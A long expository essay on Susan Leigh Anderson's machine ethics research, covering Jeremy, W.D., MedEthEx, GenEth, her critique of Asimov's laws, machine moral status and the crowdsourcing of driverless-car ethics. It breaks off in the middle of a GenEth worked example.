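# Susan Leigh Anderson's work on machine ethics and machine metaethics

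## The first programs and the founding of the field, 2004–2006

Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher and professor emerita at the University of Connecticut who works on how to make machines behave ethically. She and her husband, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, founded the field they call machine ethics. She earned her doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles. He earned his in computer science at the University of Connecticut and became a professor at the University of Hartford, according to the biographies in *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*. She specialized in applied ethics, especially biomedical ethics, which is one reason so many of the couple's examples involve patients and treatments. The couple wrote most of the technical papers together, the early ones with Chris Armen of Amherst College. She wrote several of the philosophical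 papers alone and coined the term "machine metaethics" for questions about the project itself, such as whether ethics can be computed at all.

In *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection they edited, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. Rules against hacking or copying software apply to people, who remain responsible for behaving well. Machine ethics aims to give the machine itself ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, so that it can make ethical decisions on its own. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalls that around 2000 most people considered this idea science fiction. The couple therefore kept to modest, practical systems. They wanted evidence that machines well short of full autonomy already do things of ethical concern, that a program can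 represent and compute ethics, and that principles can guide an autonomous system's behavior.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied the vocabulary for the kind of machine they had in mind. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride the camels.
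- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design. A cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near is one.
- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor knew of none in existence. He imagined a relief robot deciding whom to help first after a hurricane.
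- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor thought that the line between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be a matter of degree. He still recommended aiming for explicit agents, because he considered full agency too ambitious for now and implicit agency too limited. Susan Anderson told interviewers in 2021 that she and Michael Anderson also try to create explicit agents. Their main reason is that an explicit agent can justify what it does. A ground-proximity alarm can be right, but it contains no principle that explains why. A machine with an explicit principle can state it when asked and apply it to situations its programmers never foresaw. None of this requires consciousness, so even a very small program could qualify as an explicit agent.

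### Jeremy and moral arithmetic

The Andersons and Armen described two small programs in *Towards Machine Ethics*, a paper for a 2004 workshop in San Jose. Both implement action-based theories, which are about which act is right rather than what sort of character one should have. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in *Philosophy Now*, the Andersons explain that they were concerned with what machines do, not with the metaphysical status of machines.

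The first program, Jeremy, is named after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who thought of ethics as "moral arithmetic". Bentham's theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Anderson and Anderson (2011) wrote in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that they had first wanted to show that a program could compute the right action according to a well-known theory, and that Bentham's theory was ideal for this.

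Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, set out how Jeremy works. The user names an action and each person it affects, then picks a rough level of pleasure or displeasure for that person and a rough likelihood. The program turns the five levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three levels of likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then computes, for each action:

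Net pleasure = the sum, over all persons affected, of (pleasure × likelihood)

A fuller version of the formula also multiplies by duration. Suppose Ann and Ben share a house, and Ann is choosing between a loud party and a quiet dinner. Ann would very likely find the party very pleasurable, and Ben would somewhat likely find it somewhat displeasurable. Ann would very likely find the dinner somewhat pleasurable, and Ben would somewhat likely find it somewhat pleasurable.

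| Action | Ann | Ben | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Dinner | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

Jeremy would recommend the dinner. But if Ann decides that Ben's annoyance is "not very likely", his entry for the party shrinks to −0.2, the party scores 1.4, and Jeremy recommends the party instead. The result depends on Ann's guesses, even though the arithmetic is exact. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but reply that a human utilitarian would need the same guesses. They argue that a machine with the same data might even do better, since it can do the sums strictly, stay impartial and consider every available action.

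They object to the theory Jeremy uses, utilitarianism. They require that an action-based theory never call the same act both right and wrong, that it give an answer in every dilemma, that people can actually follow it, and that its verdicts agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism can meet the first three requirements, but most ethicists think it fails the fourth because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. It also judges acts only by their consequences, although what people deserve depends on what they have already done. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes much the same criticism of the program and adds that utilitarianism disregards context and virtue.

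### W.D. and Ross's seven duties

The second program, W.D., takes its name from W. D. Ross, the Scottish philosopher who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930. Ross held that we have several duties at once and that none of them is absolute. Each is a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. His list, which he allowed others to amend, has seven entries:

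- fidelity: keep promises and agreements;
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done;
- gratitude: return favors;
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behavior and their rights;
- beneficence: bring about the most good;
- nonmaleficence: cause the least harm;
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities.

Anderson favors Ross's theory because it keeps what is right in the rival theories without treating their principles as exceptionless. The first four duties are Kantian in spirit. Beneficence and nonmaleficence come from splitting the utilitarian principle in two. Because nonmaleficence is the stronger duty, the theory, unlike utilitarianism, does not tell you to kill one person to save five. The duty of self-improvement preserves the one sound idea in egoism, that we owe something special to ourselves. Kant's categorical imperative, which tells you to act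 only in ways that everyone could adopt, protects rights but can be criticized for ignoring consequences. Anderson objects to ranked lists of duties on similar grounds. In the 2021 interview, she said that the duty at the top of a ranking is absolute, whereas any duty can be overridden by a stronger one in some situation.

How persuasive this argument is depends on the fourth test. A utilitarian can reply that Ross's exceptions look necessary only to someone who already trusts the intuitions that support them. Hooker and Kim (2018) also challenge the Andersons, from the Kantian side. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, they derive principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons be coherent, and they count having no conflicting intuitions to deal with as an advantage over the Andersons' approach.

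The Andersons themselves point out a bigger gap in Ross's theory, which is that he does not say how to find the right action when duties conflict, except by intuition. People could then rationalize whatever they felt like doing by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. Anderson and colleagues concede that without a decision procedure, Ross's theory can fail all four of their tests: an act can be right under one duty and wrong under another, no single answer emerges, nobody knows what to do, and a rationalizer can reach a conclusion that every ethicist would reject. Some conflicts may be too close for any procedure to settle. Michael Anderson recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling Susan that "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time," and for these conflicts he would have the machine pick one option when time is up.

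W.D. was a first attempt to fill this gap. The user scores how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. According to Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, the program then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of duty satisfaction. The choice depends heavily on the weights, which the team meant to correct through feedback. Where the program's choice differed from the judgment of ethicists, the weights would change until the two agreed.

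In an invented example, you have promised to meet a friend and find a stranded motorist on the way. Driving on scores +2 for fidelity and −1 for beneficence, while stopping scores −2 for fidelity and +2 for beneficence. If both duties have a weight of 1, driving on has the higher total, 1 to 0. If the ethicists say you should have stopped, training might raise the weight of beneficence to 2, and stopping would then have the higher total, 2 to 0.

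The new weight also applies to every later case, which is a problem because a weighted sum fixes the relative importance of two duties. It cannot make a duty count for more when a third duty is also at stake. By 2006 Anderson and colleagues had concluded that linear weights were not expressive enough. They did not know whether the duties form an order, or whether precedence among them is transitive, meaning that a duty which outranks a second also outranks whatever the second outranks, so they wanted a method that assumed neither.

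The replacement comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which involves moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, adjusting each until they fit. In the Andersons' version, the team collects dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action. A machine learning program then infers a general principle from those cases. The team tests the principle on further cases and refines it wherever it conflicts with ethicists' judgments. Anderson told UConn Today that there is no agreement on which principles to program into machines. The procedure avoids this problem because it requires agreement only on cases, but the extent of that agreement limits what the program can learn.

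The method differs somewhat from Rawls's, though. For him, a judgment about a case may give way to an attractive principle, whereas in the 2006 account only the principle changes, to fit the experts' verdicts. The Andersons would not trust intuition to settle conflicts one at a time, yet they use it as their data. Their defense has to be that a consensus of ethicists, reached in advance and applied consistently, is much harder to bend to one's own convenience than a judgment made on the spot. That seems right, but it does not help if the ethicists share a mistake.

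The team also decided to start with programs that advise people and leave machines that act by themselves for later. An advisory program can serve a small group in a limited set of circumstances, get facts it cannot gather from its users, and return hard cases to them. The team expected the public to accept such a program more easily because a person still makes the decision.

### The 2005 symposium and the 2006 special issue

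The Andersons and Armen also looked for other people working on the problem. They cochaired a symposium on machine ethics, one of eight that AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, ran in parallel in Arlington, Virginia, on November 4–6, 2005. Philosophers and computer scientists attended. The contents list from AAAI (2005) has nineteen papers and a preface. The three organizers wrote on Jeremy and W.D., Moor on the nature and importance of the field, and Anderson on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Other papers covered the legal status of a nonbiological machine and the paradoxes of social robots.

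Several contributors had quite different ideas of how to build an ethical machine. Thomas Powers drew on Kant and proposed that a machine test a rule of action by treating it as a rule for everyone and checking the result for contradictions. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello also relied on logic, but without committing to Kant. They proposed to write a robot's ethical code in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, and, as Tolmeijer and colleagues report, to verify it with a theorem prover called Athena. The appeal of this approach is that it offers proof, but somebody must first write down the correct code, a task that Ross leaves unfinished.

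Marcello Guarini, by contrast, trained neural networks on example cases, without supplying any principles, to see whether they could judge new ones. His test cases involved the difference between acting and failing to act. The experiment bears on particularism, the view that moral judgment does not need general principles. But Guarini came to think that principles matter when someone has to revise a moral belief, a view that favored the Andersons' approach.

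Bruce McLaren worked from precedents. Truth-Teller, a program he had built with Kevin Ashley, compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and picks out the relevant similarities and differences. His later program SIROCCO takes an engineering case and retrieves the provisions of a professional code, and the past cases, that seem most applicable. The Andersons also rely on settled cases, but they want to derive a general principle from them, which McLaren's programs do not do. Christopher Cloos stayed with utilitarianism and sketched Utilibot, a household robot that would choose the action with the highest expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues call it a realistic thought experiment.

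Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the reviewers had turned down (the organizers offered him a poster), criticized the selection in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's worked in terms of logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He argued that whatever an intelligent machine learns from experience is liable to override ethics written as logic. His complaint about logic is too sweeping, since Jeremy does arithmetic and Cloos planned to use probabilistic models. His complaint about reinforcement learning has held up better, because developers now use it to shape part of the conduct of language models.

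Even so, the meeting gave the field a starting point. A contributor to AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) traced much of the later work in machine ethics to the meeting's discussions and called it perhaps the one event they wished they had attended. The Andersons followed it with a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in July and August 2006, which brought the subject to a wider engineering readership. Moor published his classification of agents there, and Powers, Guarini, McLaren and Bringsjord's group returned with new articles. In their own article, the Andersons and Armen presented MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser that learned its principle from cases instead of adding up weights.

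## The philosophical argument from 2005 onward: Asimov's laws, moral status and trust in ethicists

Many people who first hear of machine ethics reply that Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, has already supplied the rules. Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, answered them at the 2005 symposium. She argues that Asimov's laws are a bad basis for machine ethics and that he came to think so himself. In brief, the laws are:

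1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless obeying would break the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

Her evidence is "The Bicentennial Man", a story Asimov wrote for a book planned for the United States bicentennial. Its hero, Andrew, is an experimental robot who works as a servant for the Martin family. He carves a wooden pendant for the youngest daughter, Little Miss, and the family encourages his talent. She later helps him win the right to earn money and then his freedom, though he goes on obeying the laws. When bullies order him to undress and take himself apart, the second law requires him to obey, and the first stops him from fighting back because he might hurt them. Little Miss's son arrives just in time. In the end Andrew arranges for his brain to fail slowly,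 as a human brain does, and only this sacrifice persuades people to accept him as human.

Anderson also reads the story as a reminder of American history, especially the struggle of African Americans for freedom and acceptance. She thinks Andrew is more moral than most of the people he meets, so his makers were right to give him principles. In her view, their mistake was choosing principles that left out rights he should have had.

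Anderson argues that we can reject Asimov's laws without settling whether a robot has moral standing, which means that others must take it into account when they decide what is right. The laws make a slave of a robot that has moral standing, as Andrew does. They also leave people free to mistreat a robot that lacks it but resembles them, and this may lead people to mistreat one another.

In a note to the journal version of *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, Anderson (2007) concedes that the laws, strictly speaking, give humans no permissions. She replies that, without further rules, people will naturally take them as permission to abuse robots. A separate rule against abuse would address this worry, but the second law would still require a robot to obey anyone who broke that rule.

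In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, she adds two objections to Asimov's laws that do not depend on resemblance or moral status. She credits the first to Roger Clarke, who found inconsistencies and ambiguities in the laws. For example, a robot that can save a drowning swimmer only by breaking his arm must either injure him or let him come to harm, and the laws forbid both.

She thinks the most important objection is to the laws' fixed ranking. Preventing even a small harm takes priority over obedience, so a robot would have to take a cigarette from a smoker who had told it to leave him alone. Obeying even a pointless order takes priority over self-protection, which is why the bullies had such power over Andrew. Michael Anderson says in the same interview that a robot's duty to maintain itself should sometimes come first, for instance when its other duties are not pressing. Careful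 definitions might remove the ambiguities Clarke points out, but they would not solve the problem of a fixed ranking.

### Moral standing and other minds

To show that Andrew has moral standing, Anderson goes through the criteria that philosophers have proposed and checks him against each.

| Criterion | Proposed by | Andrew's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience, the capacity to enjoy and suffer | Jeremy Bentham, Peter Singer | He says he enjoys carving, and he quivers before the bullies |
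| Self-consciousness | Immanuel Kant | He asks a robot surgeon to operate on him and explains that he too is a robot |
| Capacity to desire the thing one has a right to | Michael Tooley | He tells a court that he wishes for freedom |
| Moral agency | Tibor Machan | He finds creative ways to follow the laws |
| All of these, plus reason, communication and emotion | Mary Anne Warren | He shows little emotion until he whispers "Little Miss" as he dies |

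None of these criteria applies to all humans and only to humans. Self-consciousness, for example, excludes very young children and includes great apes. Anderson concludes that people are not justified in granting moral status only to their own species. She gives little weight to emotion, since strong feelings often stop people from acting on their principles, and she sees no reason why a robot without emotions could not take suffering into account.

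If only moral agents have rights, as Machan holds, then anyone who made a machine moral would also have made something with rights. Anderson replies that Machan confuses having rights with having duties, because young children have rights but no duties. She also denies that following moral principles is enough for moral responsibility. A responsible agent must intend its action and must, in some sense, have been able to do otherwise, and both are hard to establish in a machine. So a machine can choose the right action on principle while the people who designed it and gave it the principle remain responsible.

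Anderson did not choose among the criteria in 2005, but in the 2021 interview she chooses sentience, arguing that only a sentient being would care what happens to it. But nobody can check whether another being is sentient. Asimov can tell his readers that Andrew suffers, but if a real robot said everything Andrew says, a skeptic would answer that somebody had programmed it to. Little Miss points out that she cannot see what her own father feels either. This is the philosophical problem of other minds, and it is harder to answer for robots because other people share our biology as well as our behavior. Anderson and Anderson report that the philosopher Steve Torrance thinks only organic beings are genuinely sentient, which would exclude machines. His claim is a strong one, given that nobody can observe sentience from outside.

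Anderson thinks designers can proceed before the question of machines' moral status is settled. She and Michael Anderson aim to create only explicit ethical agents, not full ones. Until machines show the qualities of a full agent, she says, people need not worry about respecting their autonomy and may design them to serve. But a dog can suffer without being a full ethical agent, so by her own criterion a machine could have moral standing long before it had any autonomy to respect.

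### Treating machines as if they had standing

Anderson applies an argument from Kant to machines whose feelings nobody can verify. Kant thought that animals have no moral standing and exist to serve human ends, but he condemned cruelty to them because a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people. On his view, a master owes it to humanity, rather than to the dog, to keep a faithful old dog until it dies, much as he would owe something to a human servant.

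Anderson applies this to robots and adds that the argument gets stronger the more a machine resembles a person in looks or function. In 2005 she qualified this by saying that people may still make such a machine work for them and that it does not gain the same standing as a human being. In her 2007 notes she adds that she does not necessarily agree with Kant that animals and robots lack standing. By 2021 she put the conclusion more strongly, arguing that people should treat a machine that resembles a person or an animal as if it had moral standing, because they may never know whether it is sentient.

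The argument can work for a machine that feels nothing, since none of its premises is about the machine's feelings. It depends on whether abusing humanlike machines makes people treat one another worse. Anderson illustrates this with the bullies who insult Andrew's rescuer after tormenting Andrew, but that scene is fictional. People who smash a robot might become crueler, or they might keep robots and humans separate in their minds, and only research on actual people could show which.

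Even if the premise is true, the protection depends on how closely something resembles a human, not on whether it can feel. It would cover a lifelike doll that feels nothing but exclude a sentient machine that looked and acted like nothing familiar. Manufacturers could also avoid the duty by making their products less humanlike. If someone could abuse a robot without becoming harsher toward people, the argument would give them no reason to stop. For a machine that might be sentient, a direct appeal to caution would be better, because the possibility that it can suffer is already a reason not to hurt it.

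### Advisors before autonomous machines

The question of status also gave Anderson her main reason for starting with programs that advise people. In the 2005 paper she calls it "even better" than the practical reasons already in the team's plan, such as the smaller task and easier public acceptance. A program that advises on ordinary human dilemmas only has to consider the people involved. If a machine acts for itself, its own moral status also has to be settled, because nearly every ethical theory requires an agent with moral standing to take itself into account. Suppose a robot could rescue a cat from a fire but would be destroyed doing so. Whether it should go in depends partly on whether its destruction matters morally.

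By 2021 she thought this less important. Asked whether an ethical machine should regard itself as having moral standing, she answered that it need not determine its own status to decide how to treat others. Michael Anderson added that they give a robot a duty to maintain itself only so that it can keep serving its user. If they are right, most of the "even better" reason disappears, although cases like the fire remain. The practical reasons still hold. The strongest is that an advisor can hand a disputed case back to a person, whereas an autonomous machine must either do nothing or choose arbitrarily.

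Whitby (2011), in *On Computable Morality*, points out that machines already give moral advice in many settings and asks whether people are ready to accept it. A tired nurse who always follows a program's recommendations is in effect letting it decide, even though she is formally in charge.

### The 2011 volume and the case for computing ethics

*Machine Ethics*, the Andersons' 2011 collection from Cambridge University Press, has 31 chapters in five parts, which cover the nature of the field, its importance, unresolved issues, approaches, and visions of the future. According to its contents list, Susan Anderson wrote four chapters alone: *Machine Metaethics*, *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, a new version of the Asimov critique, and a closing piece on how machines might improve human ethics. The couple wrote another together, on prima facie duties. Cambridge's web pages for individual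 chapters wrongly list the two editors as authors even when other people wrote the chapter.

Contributors included Moor, Torrance, Clarke, McLaren, Guarini and Powers, as well as Luciano Floridi, who wrote on the morality of artificial agents, and Deborah Johnson, who argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. The editors gave skeptics a lot of space. In *What Matters to a Machine?*, McDermott (2011) argues that ethical behavior is extremely hard to automate, since it would require solving all of AI and even that might not be enough. McLaren, Helen Seville and Debora Field objected to the goal itself because they were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions.

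Anderson (2011), in *Machine Metaethics*, asks what that goal is. Her answer is a machine that uses ethical principles itself, not one whose designer followed them when building in its limits. In the 2005 paper she gives a sign by which to recognize it: the machine can judge a dilemma it has never met. She calls the claim that ethics is computable a "belief, or hope", and her case for it, spread over several papers, has four steps:

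1. At least one serious theory is already a calculation. Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, cites act utilitarianism, the theory behind the program Jeremy.
2. Prima facie duties fit experts' judgments better than any single absolute duty does.
3. A machine could learn the decision procedure that Ross left out by generalizing from cases with agreed answers.
4. The result need not cover every dilemma. Ethics in a machine cannot be more complete than ethical theory itself, and a machine that works in a limited domain needs answers only for that domain.

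The third step is the uncertain one. For any finite set of consistent verdicts, there is some rule that fits, even if it only lists the verdicts, so finding a rule proves little. The rule also has to give the right answers in new cases, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Anderson is willing to give up completeness but not consistency. People abandon their principles when they are carried away by emotion, whereas a machine can apply the same principle every time. This is an advantage if the principle is sound, but a machine with an unsound principle will repeat the same mistake in every case, without the second thoughts that might lead a person to stop.

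Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who also contributed to the volume, distinguish three kinds of design in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). A top-down design turns an ethical theory into instructions, a bottom-up design lets acceptable behavior develop through learning or simulated evolution, and a hybrid combines the two. The Andersons' utilitarian program Jeremy is top-down. Their later method is a hybrid, since philosophers supply the duties and the principle that settles conflicts between them is learned from cases. It remains closer to the top-down end because the learning produces an explicit principle that people can read.

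Wallach and Allen saw promise in building machines with virtues, which people acquire by habit but can also describe. Anderson assumes that making virtues precise requires restating them as actions. Explicit principles also fit her requirement that a machine justify its behavior in terms that people find intuitively acceptable.

### Trust in ethicists and the consensus rule

Since the agreed cases come from ethicists, the method depends on ethicists knowing something that other people do not. Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2007 that ethics looks easy because everyone makes ethical decisions daily, but that this does not make everyone an expert. In the introduction to the 2011 volume, they tell AI researchers to defer to ethicists on what behavior is acceptable and even on whether a machine's behavior raises an ethical concern. Michael Anderson's reason, in the 2021 interview, is that untrained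 judgment is partial and inconsistent and misses many relevant factors. That is a good argument for consulting ethicists about what to consider, but a weaker one for trusting their final verdicts, because nobody can check an ethicist's record as they can check a doctor's by seeing whether patients recover.

Anderson argues against ethical relativists, who would say that ethicists have nothing to be expert about. She defines ethical relativism as the view that when people disagree about whether an action is right, both sides are correct. Relativists, she argues, could not criticize even the most heinous acts, or say that the United States improved morally when it extended rights to Black people and women. Ethicists also agree on a great deal, for instance that slavery is wrong. In her 2007 notes, she says that such agreement is enough to reject complete relativism, even if some dilemmas are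 never resolved.

A relativist could reply that agreement may come from a shared upbringing, and that a view can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. But designers of ethical machines do not have to refute relativism, because they need verdicts that nearly everyone accepts, and those are just as usable if relativism is true.

The Andersons write that it would be unwise to develop machines that function autonomously in areas where ethicists disagree about acceptable behavior. This rule is sensible as a first precaution, but applying it requires deciding who counts as an ethicist. In 2021 Anderson specified applied ethicists who know the domain. But strict utilitarians and Kantians are ethicists too, and a team could still produce agreement by choosing people who trained in the same tradition.

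She also gives no figure for how much agreement is enough. One dissenter could keep a useful machine switched off if the rule required unanimity, while hardly anything would count as controversial if it required only a bare majority. The rule also applies to whole areas, although ethicists may agree on most cases in an area and disagree on a few. A machine could act in the settled cases and refer the others to a person, as an advisor does. That works for a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, but not for a car about to crash, because it has no time to consult anyone.

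Keeping machines out can also do harm. Anderson herself insists that no action around people is ethically neutral, because there are always better and worse things to do. The 2011 introduction gives the example of a simple reminder robot in a demonstration video. The robot lectures a woman about her pills while a relative watches over the internet, and when she sends it away in front of guests, it says, "You don't love me anymore." If Anderson's claim applies even to that exchange, it also applies to a decision to forbid a technology. If human drivers kill more people than driverless cars would, more people will die while we wait for ethicists to agree.

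### Public opinion on driverless cars

Susan Leigh Anderson said in 2021 that until recently she and Michael Anderson had opposed machine autonomy wherever life-and-death decisions arise. Discussions with Edmond Awad persuaded her otherwise. Awad is one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, start from the ethics commission on automated vehicles that Germany set up in 2016. Its guidelines were firm where few people disagreed and inconclusive on harder questions. One rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but then accepts that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The team proposes that experts who cannot agree may use citizens' preferences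 as a tie-breaker. To guard against a tyranny of the majority, experts choose which features to include in the dilemmas put to the public. A machine learning program then infers a rule from the answers.

The team tried this on sixteen Moral Machine dilemmas, using about 15,500 responses from about 1,200 people. Most Moral Machine users are college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and the team says a nationally representative sample would be better. In all sixteen dilemmas, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally. In one, this meant killing two girls who were crossing illegally to save one boy who was not.

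A single condition on legality would have fitted all of these answers, but the rule the program inferred also includes conditions on how many males, females and young people each action spares. The German guidelines strictly prohibit distinctions by age or gender, and Awad and colleagues call that prohibition difficult to argue against. Experts would therefore have to inspect the learned rule as well as the dilemmas.

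In the interview, Anderson says everyone agrees that causing the least harm is a central ethical concern, and she takes it as clear that driverless cars would cause less harm than human drivers. The public resists them, partly because of a death in Arizona. She argues that if letting people vote on the rare fatal dilemmas and "adopting the majority's view" would win acceptance for the cars, fewer people would die overall. This argument does not require the majority to be right, and she expects ethicists and others to challenge bad policies later, as they challenge bad laws.

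Members of the Moral Machine team are more cautious. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that nobody should translate the site's results directly into policy. They would use the results to inform experts, who may overrule the public but should be ready to explain why. For example, the public largely favored sparing children over the elderly, but the German commission rejected any discrimination by age. The experts had reached a view on that question, so public opinion wasn't needed to settle a disagreement among them.

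Anderson also maintains that the change is consistent with her old position that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, since humans give the cars their rules and remain accountable for the results. This is true of a car that follows a fixed list of choices that people voted on, but such a car only carries out other people's ethical decisions, which by her own definition is not machine ethics. The rule in the 2020 paper goes beyond such a list. The team applies it to a choice among three actions, although the public had judged only pairs, so the machine works out an answer that nobody voted for.

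## Learning ethical principles from ethicists' judgments, 2005–2018

Susan Anderson's case for computing ethics depends on a machine being able to learn, from cases that ethicists have already decided, how to settle conflicts between duties. The team first tried this with MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a doctor has recommended, the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

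The team took its duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, partly because it thought biomedical ethicists agreed with one another more than other applied ethicists did. The three relevant duties are nonmaleficence and beneficence, which are also on Ross's list, and respect for autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and acts without outside pressure or inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

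Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for autonomy, accepting a less autonomous one scores +1, and trying again always scores −1. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm at stake and the lost benefit each have three possible levels, which makes 18 combinations. The program asks users questions about the case and converts their answers into scores.

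Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18. They took the right answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The last column gives the duty differentials (the better action's scores minus the worse action's) in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| The patient refuses | Reason | Right action | Differentials |
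|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life | Long-standing religious belief | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | A false rumor that it is unsafe | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | He has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face | He is resigned to being an outcast, and the doctor suspects depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

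MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming (ILP), a method that infers explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. Swapping the two actions in a positive example produces a negative one. The program looks for a rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. It found four clauses, any one of which is enough to make one action preferable to another. Here ΔN, ΔB and ΔA are the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

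- ΔA ≥ 3. This settles the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous, and the doctor should accept it.
- ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1. This settles two more, in which the refusal is less than fully autonomous but does no harm and costs the patient little or nothing.
- ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2. This settles six cases in which a less than fully autonomous refusal would do some harm, so the doctor should try again.
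- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2. This adds only the man with the facial growth, the case that produced it.

Under the learned principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if it involves any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The Andersons wrote in Philosophy Now that this principle was implicit in ethicists' judgments but that nobody had stated it before. They also thought it supported Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help. That support is limited because the ethicists' verdicts can show only that those ethicists judge as Ross did.

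One of the verdicts is also questionable. The scoring counts any second attempt as a violation of autonomy, but a doctor could correct a false rumor in a minute, which would arguably make the patient's decision more autonomous.

### Why fixed weights fail

Two of the training cases show that fixed weights like W.D.'s cannot work here. Call the weights n, b and a. Accepting the religious patient's refusal is right only if 3a > 4n + 4b. Trying again to change the cancer patient's mind is right only if 2n + 2b > 2a, which is the same as 4n + 4b > 4a. Together these require 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

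The result depends on the scale, though. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. But someone would have to know in advance that full autonomy should score that high, whereas ILP can find the exception without that knowledge.

### How GenEth builds a principle

In MedEthEx, the team fixed the duties and the scale before training began. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014) describes a program that works these out in dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, such as harm, and says which action is better. If a feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, the program infers a duty to maximize that feature. If it is present in the worse action or absent from the better one, the program infers a duty to minimize it.

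Their main example is a car that can take control from a driver who may be speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The five features are prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to people. Each feature gives a duty to maximize it. The first two cases need only the first three features.

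In Case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) for collision, lane and autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2).

GenEth starts with the most general principle, under which every action is preferable to every other, by setting the lower bound for each differential to its minimum, here (−2, −2, −2). It then raises the bounds until they exclude the negative case. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, so the principle becomes "autonomy ≥ −1".

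In Case 2 the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The old principle gets both wrong, so GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2).

This time it has to exclude two negative cases. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 removes the negative of Case 1, and raising the lane bound to −1 removes the negative of Case 2. But the resulting clause also excludes the positive version of Case 2, whose autonomy differential is −2. GenEth therefore adds another clause and raises its lane bound to 1, because a bound of 0 would include the negative of Case 1 again.

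| Differentials | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2) | Covered | Not covered |
| Case 1 reversed: (0, 0, −2) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Case 2: (0, 2, −2) | Not covered | Covered |
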